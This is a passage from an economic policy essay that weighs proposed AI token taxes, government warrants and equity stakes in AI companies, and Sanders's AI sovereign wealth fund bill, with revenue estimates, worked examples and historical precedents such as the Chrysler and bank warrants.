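A tax on providers is practical to administer because there are few of them and they already measure use for billing. Casar writes that the tax should fall on "AI providers, not consumers." But Congress can't decide who ultimately bears the cost. A provider that owes 3 percent can raise its prices by 3 percent, much as importers raise theirs when the government imposes a tariff. Irwin and colleagues call for economic modeling to estimate how much of the cost customers would bear. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are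 not profitable, so they have no profits with which to absorb a tax, although companies competing for market share might absorb one for a while anyway.

Resale could also cause the same AI to be taxed more than once. Suppose a developer sells $100 of AI to a cloud company, which resells it for $120 to a software firm, which builds it into a product that it sells to a bank for $150. If each seller owes 3 percent, the government collects $11.10, or 7.4 percent of the final price. A company that did everything itself would owe only $4.50. A law could remove this difference by giving each seller credit for the tax already paid.

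#### In-house use

A tax on revenue alone would favor companies that use their own models, because in-house use involves no sale. Google could put its AI into its own search engine tax-free, while a smaller rival that bought AI from OpenAI would pay. H.R. 10044 might close this gap, depending on which tokens it taxes. In PRIA's summary, the tax covers the value of tokens a company *processes*, which would include in-house use, but in the sponsors' announcement, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), it covers only the value of tokens that companies *sell*. Drafters of an AI Dividend should choose the broader wording, because replacing staff with an in-house model is as relevant to Bores's purpose as replacing them with a purchased service.

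#### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without paying its developer. Cuban would exempt open-source models, along with AI that runs on personal devices, to avoid discouraging innovation. H.R. 10044 taxes a company that deploys an open-weight model, but only if the company uses it to reduce workforce costs. That condition brings back the problem of proving that AI caused a job loss. A company could say it installed the model to support its staff, then leave jobs unfilled as people quit. A competitor using a model from OpenAI would pay the tax even if it never cut a job.

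This use is fairly easy to value because cloud companies rent out the popular open-weight models at public prices. If a bank processes a trillion tokens a month on its own servers with a model that others offer at 50 cents per million, the tokens are worth $500,000 and a 2 percent tax on them is $10,000 a month. Irwin and colleagues suggest finding users like this through a registry of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware, which would be a lot of surveillance to collect so little tax. At a rate of 2 or 3 percent, it seems better to exempt companies that host their own models below some generous size, since the tax saved would rarely cover the cost of the servers. At 10 percent or more, the exemption would lose serious revenue because more companies would host their own models to avoid the tax.

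#### Foreign providers

The AI Daily Brief argues that taxing American providers amounts to subsidizing foreign ones, because businesses would route their requests through companies abroad. Irwin and colleagues reply that the tax should depend on where the customer is, not where the model runs. An American company would then owe the same tax on a French model as on an American one, and American providers would not be at a disadvantage when selling abroad. Many countries already apply value-added taxes to foreign digital services this way. The tax would be harder to enforce against a small foreign provider with no American assets, but Congress could require the provider's business customers to report and pay it.

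Casar answers the concern about competition with China by saying that he is "not interested in a race to the bottom" in which workers in both countries lose. Someone worried about lost business could share that priority and still expect business to move overseas to avoid the tax. A better reply is that hardly anyone would move sensitive data overseas to save 3 percent. The concern is stronger for a compute tax, because companies can choose which country to build a data center in. Ostertag (2026), in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, warns that such a tax would drive investment abroad.

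#### Checking the numbers

Irwin and colleagues worry about cheating, so they propose that the cloud companies running the models check token counts in stages. Auditors would begin with a black-box audit, which verifies the count from outside the model. If that failed, they would charge a standard amount based on typical use of that kind of model, an approach borrowed from Norway's taxation of oil. As a last resort, the AI company would have to show auditors how the model produced its output. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two methods do not work reliably yet. One reason is that models now generate large numbers of "reasoning" tokens that outsiders cannot see before they answer. Another is that a provider might secretly run a cheaper model than the one it reports.

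Most of this is unnecessary for AI that a company sells, because a percentage tax needs only an honest record of what customers paid, and tax authorities have long experience checking sales. Token counts would matter for free and in-house use under H.R. 10044. The cloud company could help verify those counts, but Google and Microsoft run models in their own data centers, so each would be checking itself. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same requirements to such companies, but that would not make their checks independent.

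### How much money it would raise

Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $100 billion in July 2026. Annualized revenue is the latest month's or quarter's revenue extended to a full year. A 3 percent tax on $100 billion would raise about $3 billion a year, or roughly $11 for each person aged 16 and over. The federal government collects more than $5 trillion a year, so the tax would increase its revenue by less than a tenth of 1 percent.

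The $3 billion is a rough estimate. It leaves out AI revenue at Google, Microsoft and every other provider, which would raise the total. It also includes sales to customers outside the United States, which a tax based on the customer's location would not reach. Finally, it assumes that the tax would not lead anyone to buy less, which is a reasonable simplification at a rate of 3 percent but not at 30 percent.

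| Design | Base | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent of token value | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| 3 percent of revenue, as in H.R. 10044 | $100 billion | $3 billion |
| 10 percent surcharge, as Weinberg proposes | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| 50 cents per million tokens, Cuban's ceiling | 20 quadrillion tokens | $10 billion |

Cuban expects his plan to raise roughly $10 billion a year, according to Stocktwits' *Billionaire Mark Cuban Says Crypto's Biggest Players Now Want More Regulation* (2026). At the full 50 cents, raising that much would require taxing 20 quadrillion tokens a year, or about 1.7 quadrillion a month. In October 2025, Google said that it alone was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion a month, but much of that came from products that people use for free, such as search. His estimate is therefore plausible, even low, if the tax covers free use, but much harder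 to judge if it covers only tokens that customers pay for.

None of these designs would pay for a large program at today's level of AI spending. Raising $100 billion a year would take about $3.3 trillion in AI sales with a 3 percent tax, or $1 trillion with a 10 percent tax. Bores could reply that insurance should work this way, since AI spending would presumably be far higher if AI displaced millions of workers. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports H.R. 10044, makes that argument in the sponsors' announcement, saying that if the predictions of mass job loss are wrong, the tax "will raise little revenue." She may be mistaken, because the tax is charged on AI use, and employment determines only the trigger or, in H.R. 10044, the rate. AI could become a huge business by helping people work faster, and then a token tax would raise a lot of money while employment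 stayed high.

### Jobs instead of checks

H.R. 10044 would put its revenue into a trust fund rather than pay anyone a dividend. The fund would support a new Department of Labor agency, the Work Protection Administration, named after the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of people during the Great Depression. The agency would award competitive grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits in 17 areas, including child care, housing, infrastructure and local news.

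Under PRIA, a grant would have to create full-time jobs of at least 30 hours a week, with health coverage comparable to that of federal employees and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. A person would have to perform the main duties, so a city couldn't use the money to buy AI. Up to 20 percent of the fund each year could pay for job training. The bill would also give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year through 2031 to study AI's effects on work, including lower pay and shorter hours. This research would help fill the data gaps that make a trigger so hard to write.

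Casar told the Times that he finds "a small universal basic income for everyone dystopic" and that Americans want to contribute. He also thinks retraining isn't enough on its own when there are no jobs to train for. A jobs program has a clear advantage over a dividend because it concentrates limited money on the people who take the jobs. If each job cost $75,000 a year in pay, benefits and overhead, $3 billion would support 40,000 jobs, which would change those workers' lives in a way that an $11 dividend would not.

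But 40,000 is the total number of jobs, not the number added each year, because the same salaries have to be paid again the next year. At Goldman Sachs's June estimate of a net 11,000 jobs lost to AI each month, losses would exceed that total in under four months. The program is also slow, because a local government has to apply, win a grant and hire people, while a check can arrive within weeks. A 55-year-old former accountant may not be able or willing to take a job in construction or elder care, and Bores's plan would at least send him money.

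### The case against taxing an input

Many economists object to any tax on AI that businesses use, based on a theorem that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. Under the theorem, a government that can tax what households buy, and can also tax pure profits, should not tax the goods that businesses use to make other goods. A tax on inputs changes how companies produce things, so the economy makes less with the same resources. The government could instead raise the same money by taxing final purchases, which would leave a larger total to share.

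Suppose a company can do a job with $100 of AI or $102 of staff time. Without a tax, it chooses the AI. A 3 percent token tax raises the cost of the AI to $103, so the company uses staff instead. It spends $2 more to produce the same thing, and the government collects nothing from the tax.

Anton Korinek, who holds an unpaid position on an Anthropic advisory council, and Lee Lockwood apply this reasoning to AI in *The future of tax policy* (2026). They divide AI's economic effects into two stages. In the first, which may have begun, AI gradually displaces workers, but humans still do the consuming. Taxes on labor, which provide about three-quarters of federal revenue, bring in less, and taxes on consumption have to replace them.

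Irwin and colleagues reproduce a formula from the two economists' work for the most that taxes on labor can raise as a share of national income:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when the tax rises. If ε is 0.5 and capital's share rises from 40 percent to 70 percent, the maximum falls from 46 percent of national income to 26 percent. Federal taxes of all kinds now take about 17 percent, so the government would not reach the maximum soon, but it would need much higher tax rates on a shrinking amount of work.

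In the second stage, which they treat as hypothetical, AI systems produce and use a growing share of output. These systems might run companies by themselves and reinvest nearly everything in data centers and power plants, leaving little profit, pay or human consumption to tax. The government might then have to tax the resources that AI systems accumulate. The summary of their working paper, *Public finance in the age of AI*, also describes AI eroding labor income and human consumption as tax bases.

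For the first stage, Korinek and Lockwood support a token tax on consumer chatbots but would exempt AI used in manufacturing or research, and business purchases generally. They oppose taxes on computing power and on owning robots, comparing a compute tax to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution. Their objection would also apply to Gates's suggestion of taxing robots, unless the tax fell on the services that robots sell to households. The economist Brian Albrecht argues in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that taxing data centers discourages the investment that would make AI cheap enough for everyone.

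Their distinction is a problem for the AI Dividend. If "commercial AI consumption" means business use, Bores proposes to tax what they would exempt. If he followed their advice, a person asking a chatbot for recipes would pay the tax, while a bank that replaced 1,000 clerks with AI would not. Irwin and colleagues accept this, and would not tax a chatbot that one business sells to another. Korinek and Lockwood would tax the bank indirectly, through a broad tax on everything households buy, including banking. The United States has no federal tax of that kind. Without one, a tax on consumer AI alone would leave untaxed most of the displacement that worries Bores.

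| Proposal | What it taxes | AI that businesses buy | Models that companies host themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bores | AI use, measured in tokens | Probably taxed | Not specified |
| H.R. 10044 | The larger of token value and revenue | Taxed | Taxed if open-weight and used to cut workforce costs |
| Cuban | Number of tokens | Taxed | Exempt if open-source |
| Weinberg | Token charges | Taxed | Not specified |
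| Irwin and colleagues | Token charges | Exempt | Taxed, if the government can detect them |
| Korinek and Lockwood | Consumer purchases | Exempt | Not specified |

### When the objection weakens

The theorem assumes a government with better taxes than Congress has. The present system already distorts the choice between people and machines, because employers owe payroll tax on wages and nothing similar on AI. In the example above, about $7 of the $102 in staff costs would be payroll tax, so the work costs about $95 before tax. The company was choosing $100 of AI over $95 of labor because of the payroll tax, and the 3 percent tax on AI corrects that distortion. Casar makes this argument for his bill, and Weinberg chose 10 percent to roughly match what he says employers pay in payroll taxes. Cutting the tax on labor would correct the distortion more directly, but the government would lose revenue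 instead of raising it through a token tax.

The theorem also assumes that the government taxes profits, which is difficult for now. Many economists would rather raise corporate taxes than tax tokens, because a company can then use as much AI as it likes before the government takes a share. Casar replies that a token tax works even if employers cut jobs before AI companies earn any profit. This is a strong argument while the largest AI developers are still losing money, but it will weaken once they become reliably profitable. It also applies little to Alphabet and Microsoft, which are already profitable.

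It may also be worth slowing automation on purpose, despite some inefficiency, to give people time to adjust, because the government cannot easily compensate each person who loses from a new technology. The economist Simon Johnson thinks a compute tax is worth considering for this purpose, according to the Cato Institute (2026), which rejects the idea. Casar thinks slower adoption by big companies is "a feature as much as a bug."

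At the rates in his bill, the delay would be tiny. If prices really fall 200-fold in a year, the decline would offset a 3 percent tax in about two days. With a tenfold annual fall, it would take about five. Saving many jobs would require a tax several times larger, which would also cause larger efficiency losses.

Gordon and Patel base their criticism on this conflict in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, an August 2026 article also published by the Brookings Institution. A tax that sharply reduces the use of AI leaves little AI to tax, so one that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow AI down. They add that a token tax would raise the prices of other goods because it applies to productive uses of AI as well as wasteful ones. They doubt that any tax specifically on AI would raise enough to change the path of the federal debt, which the Congressional Budget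 Office projects will grow from 101 percent of national income to 175 percent by 2056.

They would instead tax income from capital more heavily, for example by raising the rates on corporate profits and capital gains, because most of AI's gains are likely to go to capital. Daniel Bunn and Alex Muresiano of the Tax Foundation, a research group that favors low rates and broad tax bases, also dislike the idea of a special AI tax, but they don't support taxing capital more heavily. In *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong* (2026), they argue that token taxes penalize the adoption of new technology. They expect existing taxes to capture some of the gains when investors sell their shares.

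Gordon and Patel are probably right about the federal budget as a whole. Their argument is less decisive against Bores, who wants to fund one conditional program rather than stabilize the debt. A small percentage tax on AI sales would do limited harm, and it would put a collection system in place in case AI spending grew tenfold. Irwin and colleagues would postpone the tax until AI brought transformative growth or profits, to avoid slowing early adoption. Waiting would suit the companies, but it would leave the fund empty at the start, and starting early with a 3 percent tax seems unlikely to do much harm.

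## Taking warrants in AI companies

Bores also wants the federal government to hold out-of-the-money warrants in AI companies. These could eventually raise much more than the token tax, because their value depends on what the companies are worth instead of what they sell in a year. Bores says the strike price would make the warrants pay off only if the companies are "wildly successful at replacing human labor," which is when people would most need the dividend.

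Warrants have another advantage that Bores does not mention. If a company had to give the government new shares, its existing owners' stakes would shrink immediately. With warrants, their stakes shrink only if the share price rises past the strike price, and by then their shares are worth much more.

### What the warrants would be worth

When the government uses a warrant, its gain per share is the larger of zero and the share price minus the strike price:

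max(0, S − K)

Here S is the share price and K is the strike price. Suppose a company is worth $2 trillion and has 10 billion shares, so each costs $200. The government holds warrants for 1 billion new shares, 10 percent of the existing number, at a strike price of $400, which corresponds to a valuation of $4 trillion. If the company's value rises to $10 trillion, a share costs $1,000 and the warrants seem to be worth $600 each, or $600 billion in total.

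The true figure is lower because using the warrants creates new shares, which dilutes everyone's holding, including the government's. The government pays the company $400 billion for its 1 billion shares. The company is then worth $10.4 trillion, divided among 11 billion shares, or about $945 each. The government's gain is $545 per share, or $545 billion in total. In general, the warrants are worth

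w / (1 + w) × max(0, V − X)

where w is the number of warrants as a fraction of existing shares, V is the company's value and X is the valuation that matches the strike price.

| Company's value | Warrants on 10 percent, struck at $4 trillion | The same number of new shares, received free |
|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | Nothing | $182 billion |
| $3.9 trillion | Nothing | $355 billion |
| $5 trillion | $91 billion | $455 billion |
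| $10 trillion | $545 billion | $909 billion |
| $20 trillion | $1.45 trillion | $1.82 trillion |

At $3.9 trillion the company has almost doubled in value and the government still gets nothing.

The Treasury would not have to pay $400 billion to use its warrants. Most warrant contracts allow a net settlement, in which the company hands over only enough shares to cover the gain. In the example, that would be about 577 million shares, or 5.5 percent of the company.

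The table shows what the warrants would be worth if the government cashed them in at each valuation. Before they expire, they are worth more, because investors will pay for the chance that the shares will rise later. The standard formula for pricing options puts the example warrants at roughly $90 billion on the first day if they last ten years, and roughly $50 billion if they last five. These estimates assume a 4 percent interest rate and a share price that typically moves by 50 percent a year, which is a lot for a large company but plausible for an AI developer. The existing owners would lose about the same amount as soon as investors learned of the warrants. Ten-year warrants would therefore cost them about half as much as giving the shares away, but Bores could not honestly tell shareholders that they would pay nothing unless AI took over the economy.

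### Do warrants pay when people need the money?

Bores assumes that the companies will become more valuable as people lose jobs. They might not, because a company's value depends on how much it can charge for replacing a worker.

Suppose AI takes over work for which employers used to pay $1 trillion a year. If AI companies can charge half that amount, keep 30 percent of it as profit and trade at 25 times their yearly profit, they become $3.75 trillion more valuable. If competition or free open-weight models push the price down to 5 percent of the old wages, the same assumptions give a gain of only $375 billion, and probably less, because the companies' margins would shrink too. The same people lose their jobs in both cases, but in the second the warrants may well be worthless, and the savings go to the employers who bought cheap AI and to their customers.

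This is a realistic danger, given how quickly token prices have fallen. MBI Deep Dives' *Frontier AI Economics* says that frontier model developers still face a fairly wide range of possible outcomes, and that their private valuations show little sign of it. The token tax, Bores's other main source of revenue, would not make up the difference, because a percentage tax also brings in little when AI is cheap.

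The warrants could also pay without any fall in employment, if AI companies grew enormously by discovering drugs or making employees more productive. Even fairly normal growth could be enough. A share price that grows 7.2 percent a year, an ordinary rate for the American stock market, doubles in ten years, which would bring it to the strike price of a ten-year warrant set at twice today's price. Congress could raise the strike price in line with a broad stock index, so that the warrants paid only if AI companies did much better than other companies. But an early gain does little harm if the money goes into a reserve for the dividend.

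Recessions are a more awkward problem. Goldman's economists found that companies have saved their automation layoffs for downturns in the past. If they do so again, the trigger may fire just after share prices have collapsed. The fund would be better prepared if it had already sold some of its holdings.

A stake in the whole stock market would protect the dividend if AI became cheap, because some of the gains would then go to the companies that use AI. The law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz calculate in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that collecting 2 percent of the stock of every company listed on American exchanges would raise a trillion dollars. They have reparations in mind, but the same method would suit an AI Dividend better than a stake in a few AI developers. It would also be much harder to pass, since every listed company would have a reason to oppose it.

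### Terms of the contract

Bores refers to both "frontier AI firms" and "major AI companies." A narrow reading would cover a few developers and leave out Nvidia, which supplies many of their chips and might keep more of the profit than they do. Some developers belong to larger businesses. Alphabet's shares could rise above the strike price because of search advertising, and the government would then profit from something unrelated to AI or jobs. That would be a harmless windfall for the public, but it would weaken the argument that AI profits would pay for the damage AI causes.

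The contract should set the strike price per share rather than as a total valuation, because a company that raises $500 billion by selling new shares becomes $500 billion more valuable without making its existing owners any richer. The contract should also lower the strike price if the company pays an unusually large dividend or splits off its most valuable business, since either would reduce the share price. Private investors routinely demand such protections.

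Warrants that last five or ten years could expire too soon. Dynan and colleagues' scenarios for AI's effect on the economy span 30 years, and warrants that expired in year ten would not help someone who lost a job in year fifteen. Congress could instead collect a smaller batch of warrants every year, each with a ten-year life and a strike price based on that year's share price. That would also avoid basing every strike price on the share price in a single month. But later batches would have higher strike prices if the companies kept growing.

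Warrants carry no votes, but the shares they turn into normally do. Bores does not say whether the government should use those votes. He would pay for oversight of AI separately, out of the dividend's revenue, so he does not seem to need the votes. Giving them up would answer several objections to public ownership.

The law should also set in advance when the Treasury sells. If the Treasury chose when to sell, people would suspect it of acting on inside knowledge, since other parts of the government know about upcoming contracts, lawsuits and safety rules. A fixed schedule would remove most of that suspicion, though some sales would be badly timed. For example, the Treasury could auction a twentieth of the holding every quarter once the share price had stayed above the strike price for a year.

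### Pricing after Anthropic's listing

The $2 trillion company in the example is about the size of Anthropic, which went public on November 19, 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and the first day's trading valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

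Before the listing, a drafter would have had to base the strike price on Anthropic's latest private funding round. Such rounds are months apart, and investors in them often buy shares with special rights, so the headline valuation is a poor guide to what an ordinary share is worth. The law can now use the public share price instead. Once options on the stock are trading, the Treasury can also use their prices to estimate what the warrants are worth.

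Even a public share price can be a poor basis for the strike price on any given day. Terrats reported in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026) that the shares fell below $83 within a week. By December 4 they were about 45 percent above that, at about $120. A strike price of twice the current price would have been less than $166 on the worst day and about $241 two weeks later. An average over several months would be safer, provided the period ended before Congress announced the plan, since the announcement would itself move the price.

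The listing also makes warrants politically harder to take. The owners whose shares would be diluted now include ordinary savers, and any rise in the share price before Congress acts also raises the strike price. Bores was right in this respect when he warned that it would be "far harder" to demand stakes after companies have captured the value.

### How the government could obtain them

Stan (2026) writes in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism exists for giving the public a share of a company like OpenAI. Congress would have to create one, and its method would determine whether the warrants raised any revenue.

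The government would pay about $90 billion for the ten-year warrants in the example if it bought them at a fair price. Buying them is legally simple, but it turns the plan into an investment of taxpayers' money that could have gone directly into the dividend fund.

The government could instead demand warrants in return for something the company wants. It has usually done so with companies in trouble. The leading AI companies are not asking for a rescue, but they do want federal contracts, export licenses, and land and power for data centers. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* describes a similar bargain, in which the Trump administration lets the chip designers Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in exchange for a portion of the revenue. Critics call that arrangement an export tax, which the Constitution forbids. Bargaining also works only with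 companies that want something from the government, and an official who needs warrants from a company may approve a license that he should refuse.

A tax payable in securities would apply to every company on the same terms. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who developed this idea for shares, rely on a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The Court reasoned that shells were "ordinary articles of commerce," and the professors think company stock qualifies too. Their argument is reasonable but untested. A company would have to create the shares or warrants on the government's orders, whereas shells already exist when the state collects them. Opponents would probably call the tax a seizure of property without compensation. They could also call it a direct tax on property, which Congress must divide among the states by population.

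A tax fits the AI Dividend best of the three methods. It costs the Treasury nothing and leaves officials little discretion, and a levy worth 4 or 5 percent of a company would look less like confiscation than a demand for half.

### What earlier stakes returned

The federal government has taken warrants or shares several times, and its returns have varied enormously.

| Company or industry | What the government provided | What it received | Return |
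|---|---|---|---|
| Chrysler, 1980 | $1.2 billion in loan guarantees | Warrants on 14.4 million shares at $13 | $311 million in 1983 |
| Banks, from 2008 | About $205 billion in capital | Preferred stock and ten-year warrants | About $8 billion from the warrants |
| Airlines, 2020–2021 | About $54 billion in payroll support | Promissory notes and five-year warrants | About $557 million from the warrants in 2024 |
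| Intel, 2025 | About $11 billion in grants | Almost 10 percent of the company | Worth over $50 billion by spring 2026 |

The Chrysler warrants are the closest match to Bores's design, because their strike price was well above the share price when the company was near bankruptcy. After it recovered, Chrysler repaid the guaranteed loans seven years early and asked the government to give up the warrants. The Treasury auctioned them instead, and Chrysler bought them back with the highest bid. An AI company that owed the public $545 billion would lobby much harder to have its warrants canceled, so the law should forbid canceling them or selling them except at auction.

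The bank rescue shows why the auction matters. At first, Treasury negotiated a price with each bank that wanted to buy back its warrants. In July 2009, the Congressional Oversight Panel, which monitored the rescue, estimated that the first 11 banks had paid only about two-thirds of what their warrants were worth. Treasury later auctioned many of the remaining warrants. It also agreed not to vote any shares it acquired through the warrants, which is a useful model for the AI Dividend.

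The airline warrants brought in an amount equal to about 1 percent of the aid. Treasury had asked for few warrants relative to the money it gave out, and some airlines' shares never recovered much. The number of warrants matters as much as their design, and Bores has not said how many the government would take.

President Trump likes to cite Intel as a success. In August 2025, his administration converted roughly $11 billion in subsidies and grants into a stake of nearly 10 percent, according to Quartz's *Scott Bessent rules out a U.S. stake in Nvidia after Intel deal*. The stake was worth about $10 billion when he negotiated it, according to Fortune (2026), and over $50 billion eight months later, according to *President Trump on being America's CEO-in-chief*. Trump has claimed that "we made about $50 billion on that deal" (CEOInterviews, *Donald Trump on government equity stakes*). The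 profit on paper was closer to $40 billion, since the government had given up about $11 billion in grants for the stake.

Those were shares, which gained from the first dollar of the rise. If the government had instead taken the same number of warrants with an exercise price of twice the starting share price, they would have been worth about $30 billion before dilution. That is still an excellent result, but Intel's fivefold rise is an unusual case to plan around. The case against such stakes in the same Fortune article includes the point that "most venture investments flop."

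In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the Intel deal also eliminated provisions on an earlier $2.2 billion grant that had let the government reclaim money or share in the company's profits. Some of the administration's other stakes are hard to trace because private companies do not file public reports with securities regulators. A law on warrants should require the Treasury to publish every contract and its estimated value.

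### Sanders's 50 percent tax

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont would take far more than Bores would. On June 18, 2026, he unveiled S. 4825, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would give the public half of every large AI company. A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that a government owns. His bill covers any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centers, computing equipment, advanced robotics or AI models above a certain size.

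Each company would pay the tax by issuing the government as many new shares as it already had outstanding. If it had 10 billion shares, it would issue another 10 billion, and the existing owners' stake would fall from 100 percent to 50. The company would also owe the government another share for every share it issued later, including those it gave to employees, although Sanders calls this a one-time tax. If the company paid too little, the government's target stake would rise from 50 percent to 60.

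A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund, vote the shares and place as many directors on each company's board as those votes allowed. These directors could put worker welfare, public safety and other goals ahead of the company's profits without risking a lawsuit from other shareholders. The commissioners could not own stock in AI companies, and the president could remove them only for cause.

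Sanders estimates that the fund would hold $7 trillion. Each year Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's value, or $350 billion, on direct payments and on needs such as health care and housing. That is more than 100 times what a 3 percent token tax would raise today. However, the bill only authorizes this spending, so Congress would have to vote for it every year, whereas Bores wants payments to start without a vote.

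It isn't obvious where the $350 billion would come from. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron 2026), a critique of the bill, puts the 5 percent payout at about ten times what technology companies typically pay their shareholders in cash. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* points out the same gap and reports that the fund could not sell its shares. But the bill provides only that no payment shall *require* a sale, which seems to leave the commission free to sell. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, whose proposal Sanders adopted, expect the commission to sell shares regularly.

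Cameron objects that the government must then choose between control and cash, because it loses a vote with each share it sells. He is right, but the choice would not be urgent. If the fund paid the full 5 percent by selling shares every year, its stake would fall from 50 percent to about 30 percent after a decade, which would still give it great influence. His more damaging objection is that investors would pay less for a company after the government had taken half of it with the stated aim of being able to slow it down. The fund would therefore probably never be worth $7 trillion.

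Axios also asks what happens to workers whose retirement accounts hold shares in these companies. They would lose half the value of those shares. But the richest tenth of American households own roughly nine-tenths of all stock, so most families would gain more from an equal payment than they would lose in retirement savings. The stronger practical objection is that the bill is too broad. It would cover Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, and would give each company 90 days to separate its AI business from everything else. Google could hardly separate its AI from its search engine even in three years.

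### The Trump administration's talks

*Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI pitched a government stake to Trump in early 2025, well before Sanders took up the idea. The talks were about AI companies voluntarily giving up shares, with the returns going to public purposes such as dividends for every household. On June 5, 2026, Trump said that making the public a partner in AI "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

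By July, Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company contribute 5 percent of its equity, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Anthropic did not seem to have done the same, and had not discussed a stake with the White House, according to *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026). The idea then lost momentum. Cameron cites a report that Altman had privately rejected such a plan, and an October interview in which Trump said only that he "might" take a share.

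The Trump administration is now considering buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, but has not taken the proposal to the company or disclosed the size or price of the stake, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* (2026). In 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed the idea because Nvidia did not need financial support. The federal government now holds stakes in an unprecedented 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Mueller (2026) reports in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* that progressives are already considering how they would use such stakes after the 2028 election.

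The three approaches would pay out very differently for the example company. The Bores column assumes warrants on 10 percent of the existing shares because Bores has not named a figure.

| | Bores | Sanders | Altman's July suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Out-of-the-money warrants | Newly issued shares | Donated shares |
| Votes and board seats | Not specified | Yes | Not specified |
| Public's gain at $3.9 trillion | Nothing | $1.95 trillion | $195 billion |
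| Public's gain at $10 trillion | $545 billion | $5 trillion | $500 billion |

At a $10 trillion valuation, a gift of 5 percent of the company's shares is worth nearly as much as the warrants, and the shares would still be worth something if the company grew less. Bores's warrants would be clearly worth more only if the company grew even larger. If the companies are willing to give 5 percent, he should probably prefer the shares, as long as Congress writes the terms. Bearer-Friend and Polcz consider a voluntary deal a form of bribery, in which companies pay the president to delay regulation, and say a later administration can undo it. A law that required the same 5 percent from every company would remove most of that danger.

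### Owning companies and regulating them

A government that profits from a company has a reason to treat it leniently. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, who argues that Washington cannot stay neutral toward AI companies it partly owns, because it also buys from them, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them. Axios calculates in *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) that even 2 percent of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, and notes that Washington would have a financial incentive to help such companies grow.

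Warrants in a few named companies would give the government a much more specific interest in their success than corporate tax does. Supporters can answer that the government already takes 21 percent of corporate profits in tax and still regulates companies. But when a safety rule costs one company money, a competitor often earns it instead, and the Treasury taxes the competitor.

Warrants also reward risk in a way that shares do not. Suppose the $2 trillion company can continue safely at its present value, or try something that has a one-in-five chance of making it worth $10 trillion and will otherwise destroy it. The average outcome is $2 trillion either way, so a shareholder who cares only about the average has no preference. The government's warrants pay nothing in the safe case but are worth $109 billion on average in the risky one, because the government gains if the company succeeds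 and loses nothing if it fails. This is a bad incentive for a regulator of frontier AI. Bores's plan would make it worse by using part of the revenue for oversight, since the overseers' budget would then rise with the share prices of the companies they inspect.

Congress could reduce the problem by paying for oversight from ordinary taxes and giving the warrants to a separate body with no votes, no regulatory role and a fixed schedule of sales. But it could not remove the incentive entirely, because the president and Congress would still know that a strict law might shrink the next dividend. People who had lost their jobs to AI would know this too, and might come to want the companies that replaced them to succeed.

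Sanders sees ownership as a way to regulate AI companies. He wants the public to use its shareholder votes to block decisions that harm Americans. Cameron replies that a government can regulate AI by passing laws, which apply to every company and don't require buying or seizing anything. This argument is persuasive in Bores's case, since he has already helped write such a law in New York.

### David Sacks's objection

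David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, wrote, "I could almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax." He meant the stupidity of AI executives. In his view, Altman and Dario Amodei had frightened the public with predictions of massive job losses, then begun to withdraw them, and now faced the consequences. Bores uses the same predictions as a reason for his plan.

Sacks's serious objection is to state control. Ma reports that he warned nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way, and that a government with direct control of AI could use it to rewrite history, watch citizens and make benefits depend on approved behavior. Sacks expects conservatives to be the targets, but anyone who imagines their political opponents in charge could share his fear.

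This is a strong argument against giving officials board seats at every large AI company. It is much weaker against warrants without votes, which give the government a claim to money but no say over a model's answers. The government can also control AI companies without owning any of them. Bearer-Friend and Polcz note that the executive branch forced Anthropic to take its Fable model offline, although it held no stake in the company. Sacks could reply that a later Congress might restore the votes once the public depended on the payments. Bores could make that harder by having the warrants settle in cash, so the government never owned a share.

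A government may also end up owning AI companies because they fail. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, an August 2026 essay on Schneier's website, argued for public ownership if investors turned away. For now, investors are still buying, as Anthropic's record offering showed. In a later crash, Bores's warrants would be worthless just as the companies asked for help, and Congress would have to decide whether to rescue the companies. Sanders's bill would forbid using its fund to do so. Bores could copy that provision so that money meant for displaced workers did not go to the companies' creditors.

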